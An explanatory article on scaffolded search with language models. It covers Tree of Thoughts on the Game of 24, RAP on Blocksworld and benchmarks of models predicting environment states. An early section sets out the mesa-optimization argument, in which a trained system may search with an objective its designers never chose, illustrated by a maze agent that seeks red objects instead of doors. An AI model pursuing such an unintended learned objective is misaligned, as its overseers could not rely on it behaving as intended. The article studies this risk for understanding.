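# Language Models as World Model and Evaluator in Scaffolded Search

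## The four parts of a search and why language models matter to its origin

In artificial intelligence, search means finding a good answer or course of action by generating several candidates and comparing them. Chess programs search through moves, and route planners search through roads. Since about 2023, researchers have also built searches out of large language models, the text-predicting neural networks behind chatbots. A short program calls a model many times and determines what happens to its outputs, and this often solves problems that the same model gets wrong when it answers once. These systems are also relevant to the older question of how a neural network could come to run a search that no programmer wrote. AI safety researchers care about the answer because every search needs a criterion for what counts as good, and a search that arises in training may have a criterion that the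 network's designers did not choose.

### The parts

A search has four parts. The *proposer* suggests candidate next steps. The *world model* predicts the state that results from taking a step. A state describes the situation so far, such as the position on a board or the partial working on a mathematics problem. The *evaluator* scores how good a state is. The *selection rule* uses the scores to decide which candidates to keep, extend or return. A chess player uses all four when she thinks of a knight move, pictures the board after it, judges the position, and plays the move because no other move she considered was better.

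The well-known search algorithms differ mostly in the selection rule. Breadth-first search explores every option one level at a time, while depth-first search follows a single path to its end before backing up. A\* always extends the state with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated cost remaining. Monte Carlo tree search plays partial solutions out to the end and searches more where the results were good. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang et al., 2026) surveys how researchers have adapted these algorithms to language models and finds the literature fragmented.

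The terminology also varies between papers. In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) start from the textbook account of planning, in which an agent looks for possible action sequences, predicts their outcomes with an internal world model and picks the best. Their own framework has three components because they combine prediction with scoring. Li (2025) keeps the two separate in *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search*. In *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, Sharon (2026) instead splits scoring into one component that estimates how promising a partial solution is and another that tests whether a finished solution is valid.

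| Part | Li | Chen and colleagues | Sharon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | policy | generator | proposal mechanism |
| World model | transition model | inside the discriminator | implicit in the text so far |
| Evaluator | value function | discriminator | evaluation mechanism, goal test |
| Selection rule | search procedure | planning method | search strategy |

### What a language model does

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), illustrates this with the phrase "So long and thanks for", after which the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer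 text. Because the draw is random, the same question can yield different answers on different runs, which is one easy way for a search to get alternatives.

Training starts with pretraining. The developers feed the network a huge amount of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by gradient descent. This is a long series of small changes, each in the direction that reduces the prediction error. The result is a *base model*. Predicting the next word well takes more than grammar. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model needs a little arithmetic to finish "The square root of 4 is", and other sentences require facts about flowers or authors.

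A *prompt* is the text that someone gives the model to continue. If the prompt is a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, followed by a marker for the answer, then "Charles" is a likely next token, because the training text contains many questions followed by their answers. But base models do not reliably follow instructions. One early model, asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, replied with a similar request about gravity. Developers therefore train the model further, first on examples of instructions with good responses, then on people's preferences between pairs of responses.

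A *chain of thought* is the intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Users first prompted models to write one by including worked examples, and developers now train models to do it by default. It helps partly because the model can use everything it has written as input to its next step, like scratch paper. But Sharon describes a single chain as a search that explores only one path, so an early mistake carries through to the end.

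Many current models have also been trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known results. The model writes attempts, the program rewards the correct ones, and training then adjusts the weights to make responses like those more likely.

A reward based only on the final answer does not specify how the model should reach it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports particularly large recent gains in mathematics, software engineering and science from letting models spend more computation on intermediate steps before they answer.

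The word "reward" causes some confusion because people use it for the scores inside a search as well as in training. Wei and colleagues distinguish training rewards, which change the model's weights and so affect how it handles every later problem, from search rewards, which guide the work on one problem and leave the model unchanged.

### The program around the model

A *scaffold*, which many papers call a "harness", is ordinary program code that calls a language model repeatedly and decides what to do with its outputs. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, define it as a program that keeps a record between calls to a fixed model and uses earlier answers to choose later queries. The outline below shows a complete tree search, with calls to the model in capitals.

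```
kept = [problem]
repeat until a solution appears:
    candidates = []
    for state in kept:
        for step in PROPOSE(state):
            add PREDICT(state, step) to candidates
    kept = the 5 candidates with the highest EVALUATE score
```

The last line is the selection rule, the only one of the four parts that the programmer has to supply. If the model lists ten steps for each of five states, looking one step further takes 5 model calls to propose the steps, 50 to predict the resulting states and 50 to evaluate them. Many systems avoid the 50 prediction calls by treating the text written so far as the state, so taking a step just means appending it to the text.

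Gai and colleagues note that early systems that reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems ran simple loops that kept a set of candidate solutions, expanded them and occasionally pruned them by checking. They find it puzzling that such a simple method helps a strong model. Tree of Thoughts, the 2023 system that popularised the approach, uses the same kind of loop. Sharon writes that the model in such systems is a stateless component that the program calls at particular points, while the program keeps full control of the overall strategy.

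### Search that nobody programmed

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the usual vocabulary for the theoretical question. It calls a system an optimizer if the system internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching. A *mesa-optimizer* is a trained system that is itself an optimizer ("mesa" was coined as the opposite of "meta"). The definition concerns internal structure, so a network that searches and one that uses stored rules of thumb could give the same outputs on every test, even though only the first could be an optimizer.

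A mesa-optimizer's objective, the criterion its evaluator applies, is whatever happened to produce good results in training. In an example from the same paper, a system is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes, and every door in training is red. A system that looks for doors and a system that looks for red things would do equally well in training. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the second would navigate competently to the furniture. Hubinger and colleagues assume a system that searches will have a coherent objective of this kind, but they concede that nobody has established whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

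Why would training produce a searcher in the first place? The paper offers a toy model. Suppose that the environment contains *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy, and that training has a total of *P* units of optimization effort to spend. Let *x* be the amount of optimization that the trained system does for itself when it meets a situation, and *f(x)* the effort it takes to train a system capable of that. Training spreads what remains over all *N* situations, while the system can direct its own *x* at the one in front of it. Training then does best with the *x* that maximizes

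(*P* − *f(x)*) / *N* + *x*.

One more unit of *x* gains a full unit in every situation, while the extra training effort it requires is divided by *N*. Training *x* therefore becomes more worthwhile as the environment becomes more varied. Learning three good habits may be better when there are only three kinds of situation, but with a billion it is better to learn how to work things out.

The model assumes that training can simply meet the requirement *f(x)*. But gradient descent works by small changes, each of which has to reduce the error given the current values of the other weights, and the parts of a search seem to help only together. An evaluator is useless to a network that never has two candidates to compare, a world model's forecasts are useless if nothing ranks them, and a selection rule without scores has no basis for choosing. Hubinger and colleagues discuss this as a question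 of reachability, meaning that a learned algorithm has to perform well and there also has to be a path to it along which performance improves more or less steadily. They suspect that much of an optimization algorithm might need to be in place before any gain appears. This argument is informal, and its force depends on how well real training procedures get past stretches where nothing improves, but it makes it hard to see how search could get started.

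### Why language models bear on the difficulty

Language models weaken one premise of that argument, that the parts have no use on their own. Three of the parts are useful to a system whose only task is to predict text. Text contains many examples of next steps, such as the next line of a proof or the next move in a recorded chess game, and a model that predicts them well can propose them. Text also describes consequences, and to continue a story, a recipe or a worked calculation, a model has to keep track of how things stand after each event. People often write down judgements too, in code reviews, marked homework and annotated games, so a model that can predict whether "correct" or "wrong" comes next has at least a rudimentary evaluator. Each of these abilities reduces prediction error even without search.

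Researchers who build scaffolds take advantage of this. Li catalogues systems that prompt a language model to act as policy, value function and transition model, and treats the search program separately. The evaluator in Chen and colleagues' experiments is plain next-token prediction. They show the model a candidate program, ask whether it is correct, and use the probability of the token "Yes" as the score.

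So training a model to predict text produces three of the parts, even though search is not its objective, and a few lines of code supply the fourth. Most scaffolds, however, run on models that have had further training after the base stage, and some of the skill at proposing or judging on request may come from that training. It also doesn't follow that training would ever join the parts inside the network, with no outside program to do the choosing. Whether the difficulty is answered depends on that step, and the best evidence comes from models trained with reinforcement learning.

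### Where the choosing happens

Searches differ in where the selection rule runs. In an *outside loop*, the scaffold runs it, as in the outline above, and anyone can read the criterion in the code and prompts. In a *written search*, the model tries, judges and abandons approaches within one long output. The steps are visible in the text, but no code determines which attempt is selected. In a *silent search*, the whole process takes place in the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each token, and nothing is written down.

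*Inner Optimization Mechanisms in Neural Nets*, a short forum post, makes a similar division and observes that, in the silent kind, the choosing itself is easy for a network. A standard component called a ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so *b* + ReLU(*a* − *b*) is always the larger of *a* and *b*. By comparing scores in pairs, a few layers can pick the best of many. A network could therefore represent this step, but this doesn't show whether training ever finds it.

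The three kinds also differ in how much they can compute. Gai and colleagues ran Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, in a scaffold that arranged calls in a tree, some proposing solutions to competition mathematics problems and others combining them. With 85 calls per problem, it reached 43.6% accuracy. They then trained the same model on transcripts of those runs to do the whole procedure in one written pass, and its accuracy levelled off near 36%. Moving to a 4-billion-parameter model closed the gap. On a smaller task, modular arithmetic, a longer chain of thought also closed the gap.

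They back this with a proof about finding a path through a network of points. The model only has to do the trivial task of checking whether two given points are directly connected, while the program keeps track of which points it has visited. Under a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer (the standard language-model architecture) of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve every such problem by itself, even with a short chain of thought. The theorem is about the hardest cases and holds however the model was trained. The experiments are narrower because the student models were trained to imitate transcripts, and reinforcement learning might lead a model to a different procedure that works better for it. Either way, a model that takes over the choosing from its scaffold may need to be larger than the model the scaffold was using, or to write much more.

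## Tree of Thoughts worked through on one puzzle

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) puts a short search program around GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, without changing its weights. The method is small enough to follow from the first prompt to the final answer. The idea of treating a problem as a tree of partial solutions goes back to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon in the 1950s. Older search programs used hand-written rules or a network trained for the job to judge which branches looked promising, whereas Tree of Thoughts prompts the language model to do this.

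### Four decisions before anything runs

To use the method on a new problem, a programmer first has to decide how much text makes one step, which Yao and colleagues call a thought. A thought should be long enough to judge but short enough for the model to write coherently, which rules out a single token or a whole book. Yao and colleagues used one equation for an arithmetic puzzle, a word or so for a crossword, and a short plan for a piece of writing.

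The program can get several candidate next steps by sending the same prompt several times (sampling) or by asking for a list of different steps in one output (proposing). Sampling suits long thoughts, because two paragraphs drawn separately will rarely be alike. Proposing suits short thoughts, because separate samples would keep repeating the same few equations, whereas a model writing a list has its earlier entries in context and can avoid repeating them. Sharon cautions that chat models tend to fall back on a few high-probability lines of reasoning, and that a list is often less varied than separate samples.

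The evaluator can also work in two ways. In valuing, the model is given one state and rates it. In voting, the model compares all the candidates in a single prompt and picks the most promising. Voting is used for qualities that are hard to score, such as whether a passage is coherent.

The last choice is the order of the search. Yao and colleagues tried breadth-first search, keeping only the best few states at each level, and depth-first search, backing up as soon as the evaluator rejected a state. They left Monte Carlo tree search for later work. For the puzzle below, they combined the propose and value methods with breadth-first search. The program follows the loop outlined earlier, except that it runs for exactly four rounds, makes no separate prediction calls, and scores each candidate by summing three answers from the evaluator. The best five candidates go through to the next round,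 and the highest-scoring one at the end is the answer.

### The numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13

In the Game of 24, the player must make 24 from four numbers using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with each number used exactly once. Yao and colleagues illustrate their method with 4, 9, 10 and 13. A thought is one equation that combines two of the remaining numbers, so three equations reduce the four numbers to one.

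There are 30 possible first equations, because each of the six pairs of numbers has a sum, a difference, a product and two quotients. Only four leave three numbers that can still make 24: 13 − 9, 10 − 4, 13 − 10 and 9 + 10.

The exact prompts are in the code that Yao (2023) published as *tree of thought llm*. The proposal prompt gives GPT-4 the numbers and one worked example, a list of eight possible steps for 2 8 8 14. The model answers in the same format, with lines such as "13 - 9 = 4 (left: 4 4 10)". The program then extracts the numbers in the bracket and inserts only those into the next proposal or evaluation prompt. So the model proposes a step and predicts its result in the same line, and no code checks the prediction. If GPT-4 wrote "left: 4 10" by mistake, the search would continue from 4 and 10.

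The program then sends each set of remaining numbers back to GPT-4 with a second prompt, to judge whether they can reach 24. The prompt includes eight worked examples that show how to answer by trying a few combinations or by dismissing numbers that are plainly too big or too small. In the paper's illustration, the model evaluates 10 13 13 by computing (13 − 10) × 13 = 39 and 10 + 13 + 13 = 36, then answers "impossible". The other two verdicts are "sure" and "likely" ("maybe" in the paper). GPT-4 judges each set three times, and the program adds 20 points for each "sure", 1 for each "likely" and 0.001 for each "impossible". These weights are ad hoc, according to a comment in the code, but their effect is reasonable, because the model usually answers "sure" after finding a way to reach 24, and one "sure" outweighs three "likely" verdicts.

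The first level might go like this. The verdicts are invented to show the scoring, except for the "impossible" verdict on 10 13 13, which also appears in the paper's illustration.

| Proposed step | Numbers left | Three verdicts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4 4 10 | sure, sure, sure | 60 |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6 9 13 | sure, sure, likely | 41 |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3 4 9 | sure, likely, likely | 22 |
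| 9 + 10 = 19 | 4 13 19 | likely, likely, likely | 3 |
| 10 − 9 = 1 | 1 4 13 | likely, likely, impossible | 2.001 |
| 9 − 4 = 5 | 5 10 13 | likely, impossible, impossible | 1.002 |
| 4 × 9 = 36 | 10 13 36 | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0.003 |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10 13 13 | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0.003 |

The program keeps the top five. One of them, 1 4 13, is a dead end, but keeping it only adds some calls. Another, 4 13 19, can reach 24, although the evaluator never found the steps.

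At the second level, GPT-4 proposes steps from each of the five. From 4 4 10 it might list 4 + 4 = 8, which leaves 8 and 10, and 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6. These are easy to judge because two numbers can produce only a few results. 8 and 10 give 18, 2, 80, 0.8 and 1.25, so they are impossible. 4 and 6 are sure because 4 × 6 = 24. The third level produces "4 * 6 = 24 (left: 24)". When only 24 is left, the program prompts GPT-4 to combine the three equations into a single expression, and it writes (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24. A final evaluation prompt has the model check that the expression uses each input exactly once and equals 24.

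All four good first steps lead to the same pair, 4 and 6, so the five places that the program reserves for different ideas can fill up with copies of one. Sharon points out that classical search has standard techniques for detecting such duplicates, which would apply wherever a program can read the actual situation from the text, as it can here.

This example makes GPT-4 look slightly better than it is, because 4 9 10 13 is one of the five solved examples in the prompt for the final expression, and the evaluation prompt includes 4 4 10 with the verdict "sure".

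### What the tree added

Yao and colleagues collected 1,362 games from a website that ranks them by how long people take to solve them, and tested on numbers 901 to 1,000. These are moderately hard. According to the dataset's page on Hugging Face, people solve 80–90% of the puzzles in that part of the ranking, in about 10 to 15 seconds. The experiments ran between 5 and 16 May 2023.

| Method, all with GPT-4 | Puzzles solved |
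|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| Most common answer among 100 chains | 9.0% |
| Direct answer, revised up to 10 times, told each time if wrong | 27% |
| Best of 100 direct answers, with a perfect checker | 33% |
| Tree, one state kept per level | 45% |
| Best of 100 chains, with a perfect checker | 49% |
| Tree, five states kept per level | 74% |

Chain of thought does worse than answering directly, and the error analysis helps explain why. Around 60% of the chains had already failed after the first equation, meaning that the remaining numbers could no longer make 24. A chain has to write "4 + 9" before it writes out the result. The worked examples in its prompt all go straight to the answer in three steps, so none shows how to abandon a bad start and try another. If 40% of chains could still make 24 after the first equation and 4% solved the puzzle, only about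 one in ten of those still able to reach 24 did so.

With one state kept, the tree cannot go back either, so the whole gain from 4% to 45% comes from looking at several options, and the numbers each one leaves, before choosing one. The evaluator also does part of the search. When three numbers remain, trying a few combinations of them covers much of the search that is left, and "sure" often means that the model has just found the answer. Better choices also compound. If each of three steps goes right 34% of the time, all three go right 4% of the time, whereas a 77% success rate per step gives about 45%. Keeping five states then protects against errors when the state the evaluator rates highest is wrong.

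The score for the best of 100 chains is the most informative baseline because it uses a perfect checker, which the tree never had. If every chain had a 4% chance on every puzzle, 100 independent tries would solve about 98% of the puzzles, but the chains solved 49%. The successes were concentrated on some puzzles, and GPT-4 failed all 100 times on about half of the full set. Drawing more samples from the same model mostly repeats its mistakes, while the tree makes the model list alternatives and checks them early.

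The majority vote has a simpler problem. It works when a question has few possible answers, so that the right one can collect votes, but here each answer is a whole arithmetic expression, and different correct expressions can split the vote.

The 74% came from a run in a notebook, and when Yao repeated it with the published code, the score was 69%. On 100 puzzles, a five-point difference could be due to chance. *Adaptive Graph of Thoughts* (2025) cites another team's run of the method with GPT-4 that scored only 41% on 100 randomly drawn puzzles. The method's success evidently depends a good deal on details of the set-up, but even 41% is far above the score of any single chain.

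### Who supplied what

The human designers decided that a step is one equation, that a solution takes three steps, and that the list of remaining numbers is a sufficient record of the earlier steps. They wrote the prompts, including the examples that demonstrate how to look ahead. They set the number of states to keep, the number of verdicts and the points for each, and they wrote the code that reads the model's output, sorts the scores and discards the lowest-scoring states. Some of the problem-solving is already in these choices, since someone had to notice that the game breaks into three small steps and that two numbers are easy to judge.

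GPT-4 chose which equations to list, did the arithmetic, recorded the numbers left over, evaluated the states and wrote the final expression, all without extra training. The proposal and evaluation prompts don't include a state's rank or the contents of other branches, so only the program compares branches.

Yao and colleagues also checked which of the model's jobs mattered more by swapping in the weaker GPT-3.5. (They had to give it three worked examples of proposals, since one was not enough.)

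| Proposer | Evaluator | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 19% |

A weaker evaluator lowered the success rate by ten points and a weaker proposer lowered it by 43, so the bottleneck in this game is proposing the right steps. That may be particular to this game, where three quick verdicts with some trial arithmetic are often enough to judge a step.

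### What it cost

Tree of Thoughts generated about 5,500 tokens on one puzzle, at a cost of $0.74 in 2023 prices. A single chain of thought takes about 67 tokens, so the tree used roughly 80 times as many. The baseline's 100 chains used 6,700 tokens and cost $0.47, so the two methods used fairly similar amounts of computation. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) puts the tree's running cost at about 100 times that of ordinary use.

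Most of that is evaluation. GPT-4 listed six next steps for one set of three numbers and four for a pair in Hugging Face's *Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* (2025), a walk-through of the same code. If those counts are typical, and the first level yields eight, the program has 8 + 30 + 20 + 5 = 63 states to judge. With three verdicts per state and 16 calls to produce the candidates, the model generates about 200 outputs, averaging under 30 tokens each. Yao and colleagues mention obvious ways to reduce this, such as stopping once a solution is found.

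### Crosswords and short passages

The other two tasks needed different choices at nearly every point, so the method takes a lot of fitting to each task. For 5 × 5 crosswords, Yao and colleagues used depth-first search, adding one word per step for up to 100 steps. After each word, the evaluator checked whether every remaining clue still had a possible answer, and the program backtracked if any did not. Tree of Thoughts got 60% of words right and solved 4 of 20 puzzles, while chain of thought got 15.6% of words right and solved about 1% of puzzles.

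Tree of Thoughts also reports results with parts of the system removed. Without backtracking, the share of correct words fell to 20%. Without the evaluator's pruning it fell to 41.5%, although that version found the full solution to three puzzles that the complete system missed. The evaluator sometimes ruled out a word because GPT-4 did not recognise it. For example, it treated "agend", an old form of "agendum", as a misspelling of "agenda". The complete system also often failed to return the best board it had visited. If it had done so, it would have solved 7 of the 20 puzzles.

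For creative writing, the model had to write four paragraphs ending in four given sentences. It drafted five plans, voted for one, wrote five passages from it and voted again. The results averaged 7.56 out of 10 for coherence, with GPT-4 as judge, against 6.93 for planning and writing in a single pass. In a blind comparison, some of the paper's authors preferred the tree's passage in 41 of 100 cases and the single-pass passage in 21. But the much simpler procedure of asking GPT-4 to keep revising one direct answer did as well, scoring 7.67. The tree helps less where a first draft is easy to repair. It also added little on tasks that GPT-4 already handled well, such as school mathematics problems, where it raised accuracy from 86% to 90%.

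### The same kind of puzzle since 2023

These scores are for GPT-4 in May 2023, and later scaffolds have come close to a perfect score on the game. *Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection for Reliable Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 93.7% for one scaffold and 100% for its own, which also works backwards from the target. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) aims to save tokens and reaches 81% with fewer than Tree of Thoughts uses.

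Progress without a scaffold took longer to show. In early 2025 o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, solved 73% of an easier set of Game of 24 puzzles and 27% of a harder set in *Large Language Models in Numberland* (2025). Its arithmetic was fine, but it missed solutions and wrongly concluded that there were none. That June, *A Fragile Number Sense* (Rahman and Mishra, 2025) tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on easier and harder puzzles, forbidding them to write code that would try every combination. Trial-and-error search was still a weak point for them. Neither test used the 100 puzzles from 2023, so the percentages are not directly comparable with the 74%.

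Newer models are much stronger on short puzzles. In *The Token Games* (2026), where models set puzzles for one another, GPT-5.5 solved 97.6% of those it faced and the older GPT-4o solved 20.8%. Logic puzzles on a grid, which need longer searches, remain harder. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), o3 solved 3.0% of the puzzles, and Claude Opus 4.6, released about a year later, solved 27.3% when asked directly. Results also depend heavily on difficulty within one type of puzzle. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 solved all 15 instances of the grid puzzle Light Up at the three lower levels and none of the five at the hardest.

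## The language model as world model

In Tree of Thoughts, a single GPT-4 call both proposed a step and predicted its result. Reasoning via Planning (RAP), introduced at about the same time in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu et al., 2023), uses a separate prompt for prediction. This makes it easier to study how well a language model predicts and whether a search needs its predictions.

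### One model, two prompts

RAP does not change the model's weights. Most of the experiments use LLaMA-33B, an open 33-billion-parameter model from Meta. RAP uses one prompt to have the model suggest an action, and another to have it write the next state, given a state and an action. A path through the tree therefore alternates between states and actions, whereas a chain of thought for the same puzzle would usually list only the actions. The definition of a state depends on the task.

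| Task | State | Action | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks (Blocksworld) | where every block is, in English | pick up, put down, stack or unstack a block | the new arrangement |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | the values worked out so far | a new sub-question | its answer |
| Logic puzzles (PrOntoQA) | the fact in focus | a rule from the given list | the fact that follows |

In one of the word problems, Mohamed is twice 30 years old, and four years ago Kody was half his age. The first action is to ask how old Mohamed is, and the language model then predicts a state that adds his age, 60. In a logic puzzle, applying the rule "Butterflies are lepidopterans" to the state "Sally is a butterfly" gives the state "Sally is a lepidopteran".

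The Blocksworld prediction prompt explains the four actions and their restrictions. For example, the hand holds one block at a time and can only pick up a block that is clear, meaning nothing is on top of it. The prompt then gives two worked transitions, followed by the real state and action. In one worked transition, the white block is on the purple block, the purple, cyan and brown blocks are on the table, and the hand is empty. The action is to pick up the brown block.

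The description of that starting state contains eight facts. Picking up the brown block makes three of them false, because the hand is no longer empty and the brown block is no longer on the table or clear. Two new facts become true, that the hand is holding the brown block and that the brown block is in the hand. The other five don't change. The prompt has the model write out the changes before the new state, and RAP then adds the new facts and deletes the ones that no longer hold. If the next action is to stack the brown block on the white one, the hand becomes empty again, the brown block becomes clear, and the white block stops being clear. If the model omitted that last change, the search would still treat the white block as clear and could try to stack a second block on it.

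### What the scores and the code contributed

RAP runs Monte Carlo tree search, usually for 10 or 20 rounds of one path each, and gives some preference to branches it has rarely tried.

In Blocksworld, a step's score combines the log probability that the model gives to the action, after a prompt with four solved problems, with a number that rises as the predicted state meets more goal conditions. That number includes a very large bonus when the state meets them all. For word problems, Hao and colleagues sampled several answers to each sub-question and took the share that agreed with the most common one. They also prompted the model to judge whether the sub-question was helpful. The step's score is a weighted geometric mean of these two values, *a*^α × *b*^(1−α), so a step that does very badly on either gets a low score. For the logic puzzles, they used only the model's own judgement of each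 step.

The Blocksworld test had 30 problems that take at least two steps, 57 that take four and 114 that take six.

| Method | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, chain of thought | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, any of 10 chains correct | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 10 rounds | 100% | 86% | 26% |
| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 20 rounds | 100% | 88% | 42% |

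Over all 201 problems, RAP with 20 rounds solved 64% and GPT-4 about 48%, so the scaffold let a weak model outperform a much stronger one. The lead comes from the shorter problems, and on six-step problems the gap is only about two problems.

Much of the gain came from ordinary code. At each state, code lists the legal moves, so the search never considers an illegal one, whereas a model using chain of thought has to follow the rules unaided. Code also counts the goal conditions. Hao and colleagues estimate that there are up to 5⁶, or about 15,600, possible six-step plans. By the same estimate, a two-step problem has about 25, and 20 rounds could try most of them. The perfect score on the two-step problems is therefore weak evidence of the model's foresight.

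Hao and colleagues also tried different combinations of scores. In the setting they used, the search solved 88% of the problems with the standard pair, 46% with the action's probability alone, 21% with the goal count alone, and 2% with neither. The model's action probabilities therefore mattered a great deal, but nearly half of the successes also depended on the goal count, which takes a few lines of code to compute. All of these tests used the model's state predictions, so they don't show how much better the search would have done with a short program that simulated Blocksworld exactly.

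The search could recover from bad starts. In one puzzle, the chain of thought began by putting the orange block on the red one, which met one goal but blocked the other. RAP made the same mistake in its first rounds but found another route in later ones. With a stronger model, Llama-2 70B, and ten rounds, RAP solved 51% of a larger set that included longer problems, against 5% for a chain of thought, when the worked examples came from problems of any length. Its success rate fell from 76% on four-step problems to 48% on eight-step problems and 9% on twelve-step problems.

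On GSM8K the gain was small. RAP answered 48.6% of the problems correctly, against 46.8% for self-consistency, which takes the most common answer among ten chains of thought. A vote among RAP's own paths raised its score to 51.6%. In these problems the code had no legal moves to list and no goal conditions to count, and predicting the next state meant answering a sub-question, which a chain of thought does anyway. In the logic puzzles, RAP got 94.2% of the answers right, against 89.8% for self-consistency. The difference was larger for whole proofs, where RAP got 78.8% right and a chain of thought got 64.8%.

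### How well models predict the next state

Most environments are more complex than Blocksworld, which has few rules and where nothing moves unless the player moves it. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd et al., 2024) describes a test built from 31 small text games about everyday science. Each state is a structured list of objects and their properties. The test gives GPT-4 a state, an action and the game's rules, and checks whether it predicts the next state exactly.

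The test separates what an action does directly from what the environment does in response. If a player turns on a sink with a cup in it, the direct effect is that the tap is running, and the game then fills the cup. When something changed, GPT-4 correctly predicted at most 77.1% of direct effects and 49.7% of the environment's responses. For both together, its best was 59.9%. Errors were concentrated in properties that need arithmetic, common sense or some science, such as temperatures. Four of the paper's authors tried the task on five games where GPT-4 was weakest. They averaged 80% on a sample chosen so that GPT-4 would get about half right.

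Specialised training can bring a much smaller model close to GPT-4's average accuracy. *RLVR-World* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that scored 7% on the same benchmark. Training it to imitate a stronger model's responses raised its score to 33%, and reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate predictions of the next state raised it to 63%, close to GPT-4's 65%. Most of the small model's correct predictions were for actions that change nothing, where it scored 84% and GPT-4 scored 74%. When the state did change, it scored 34% and GPT-4 scored 52%.

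*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) found the same split in much newer models. It gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the full current state of a simulated software system, a command, and the command's source code, and asked them to predict the reply and every resulting change to the stored data. When the command changed nothing, the models got the new state right 99–100% of the time. When it changed something, they got it right 10–23% of the time. The range was 36–72% for a single change, but with exactly five changes no model exceeded 4%, and many predicted no change at all. A quarter of the test items involve no change, so always predicting no change would score 25% overall. The best model scored 42.3%.

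These figures probably understate what the models can do, because Liu and colleagues ran the main comparison without a chain of thought and counted only exact matches as correct. Some of the changes were also clock timestamps, which nobody could predict from the information given. More worryingly, for four of the models, 50–64% of the wrong state predictions on commands with at least three changes came with a predicted reply that was exactly right. An agent that reads only the reply would carry on from a false state without noticing the error.

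Models do much better in small worlds with regular rules, particularly after training. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares models prompted with three example transitions to a 7-billion-parameter model trained on tens of thousands of recorded interactions. The table gives the share of next states each model predicted exactly.

| Environment | Best prompted model | Trained 7B model |
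|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 66.1% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench (calls to online tools) | 0.0% | 48.9% |

Part of the gap comes from wording, since an exact match requires the environment's own phrasing. Three examples raised GPT-5's score on SciWorld from 13% to 49%, and they probably taught it little science. The training itself was ordinary text prediction on transcripts of actions and responses. So a model can learn to simulate a small world almost perfectly without any search or goal in its training, as the argument about prediction in the first section suggests.

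That ability also helped models that had to act. Li and colleagues trained agents by imitation and then reinforcement learning, and the agents that had first learned to predict the environment's responses had higher success rates in both ALFWorld and SciWorld. Those agents may have chosen actions by comparing predicted outcomes, or they may just have learned more about the environment. The success rates are consistent with either explanation.

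Open-ended environments need a looser test, because no simulator could predict details like a particular computer's process numbers. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a model trained on more than ten million interactions with seven kinds of environment, including command lines, web browsers and phone apps. The team had GPT-5.2 compare each prediction with the real response. File contents and computed results had to match exactly, while details like process numbers only had to be plausible. In June 2026, the trained model scored 58.7 out of 100, GPT-5.4 scored 58.3, and the same model without this training scored 54.7. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five qualities GPT-5.2 rated.

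### Errors over several steps

A search that looks several steps ahead feeds each predicted state into the next prediction. If each prediction is right with probability *p* and the errors are independent, all *n* steps are right with probability *pⁿ*.

| Accuracy per step | All right after 6 steps | All right after 12 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 89% |
| 95% | 74% | 54% |
| 77% | 21% | 4% |
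| 60% | 5% | 0.2% |

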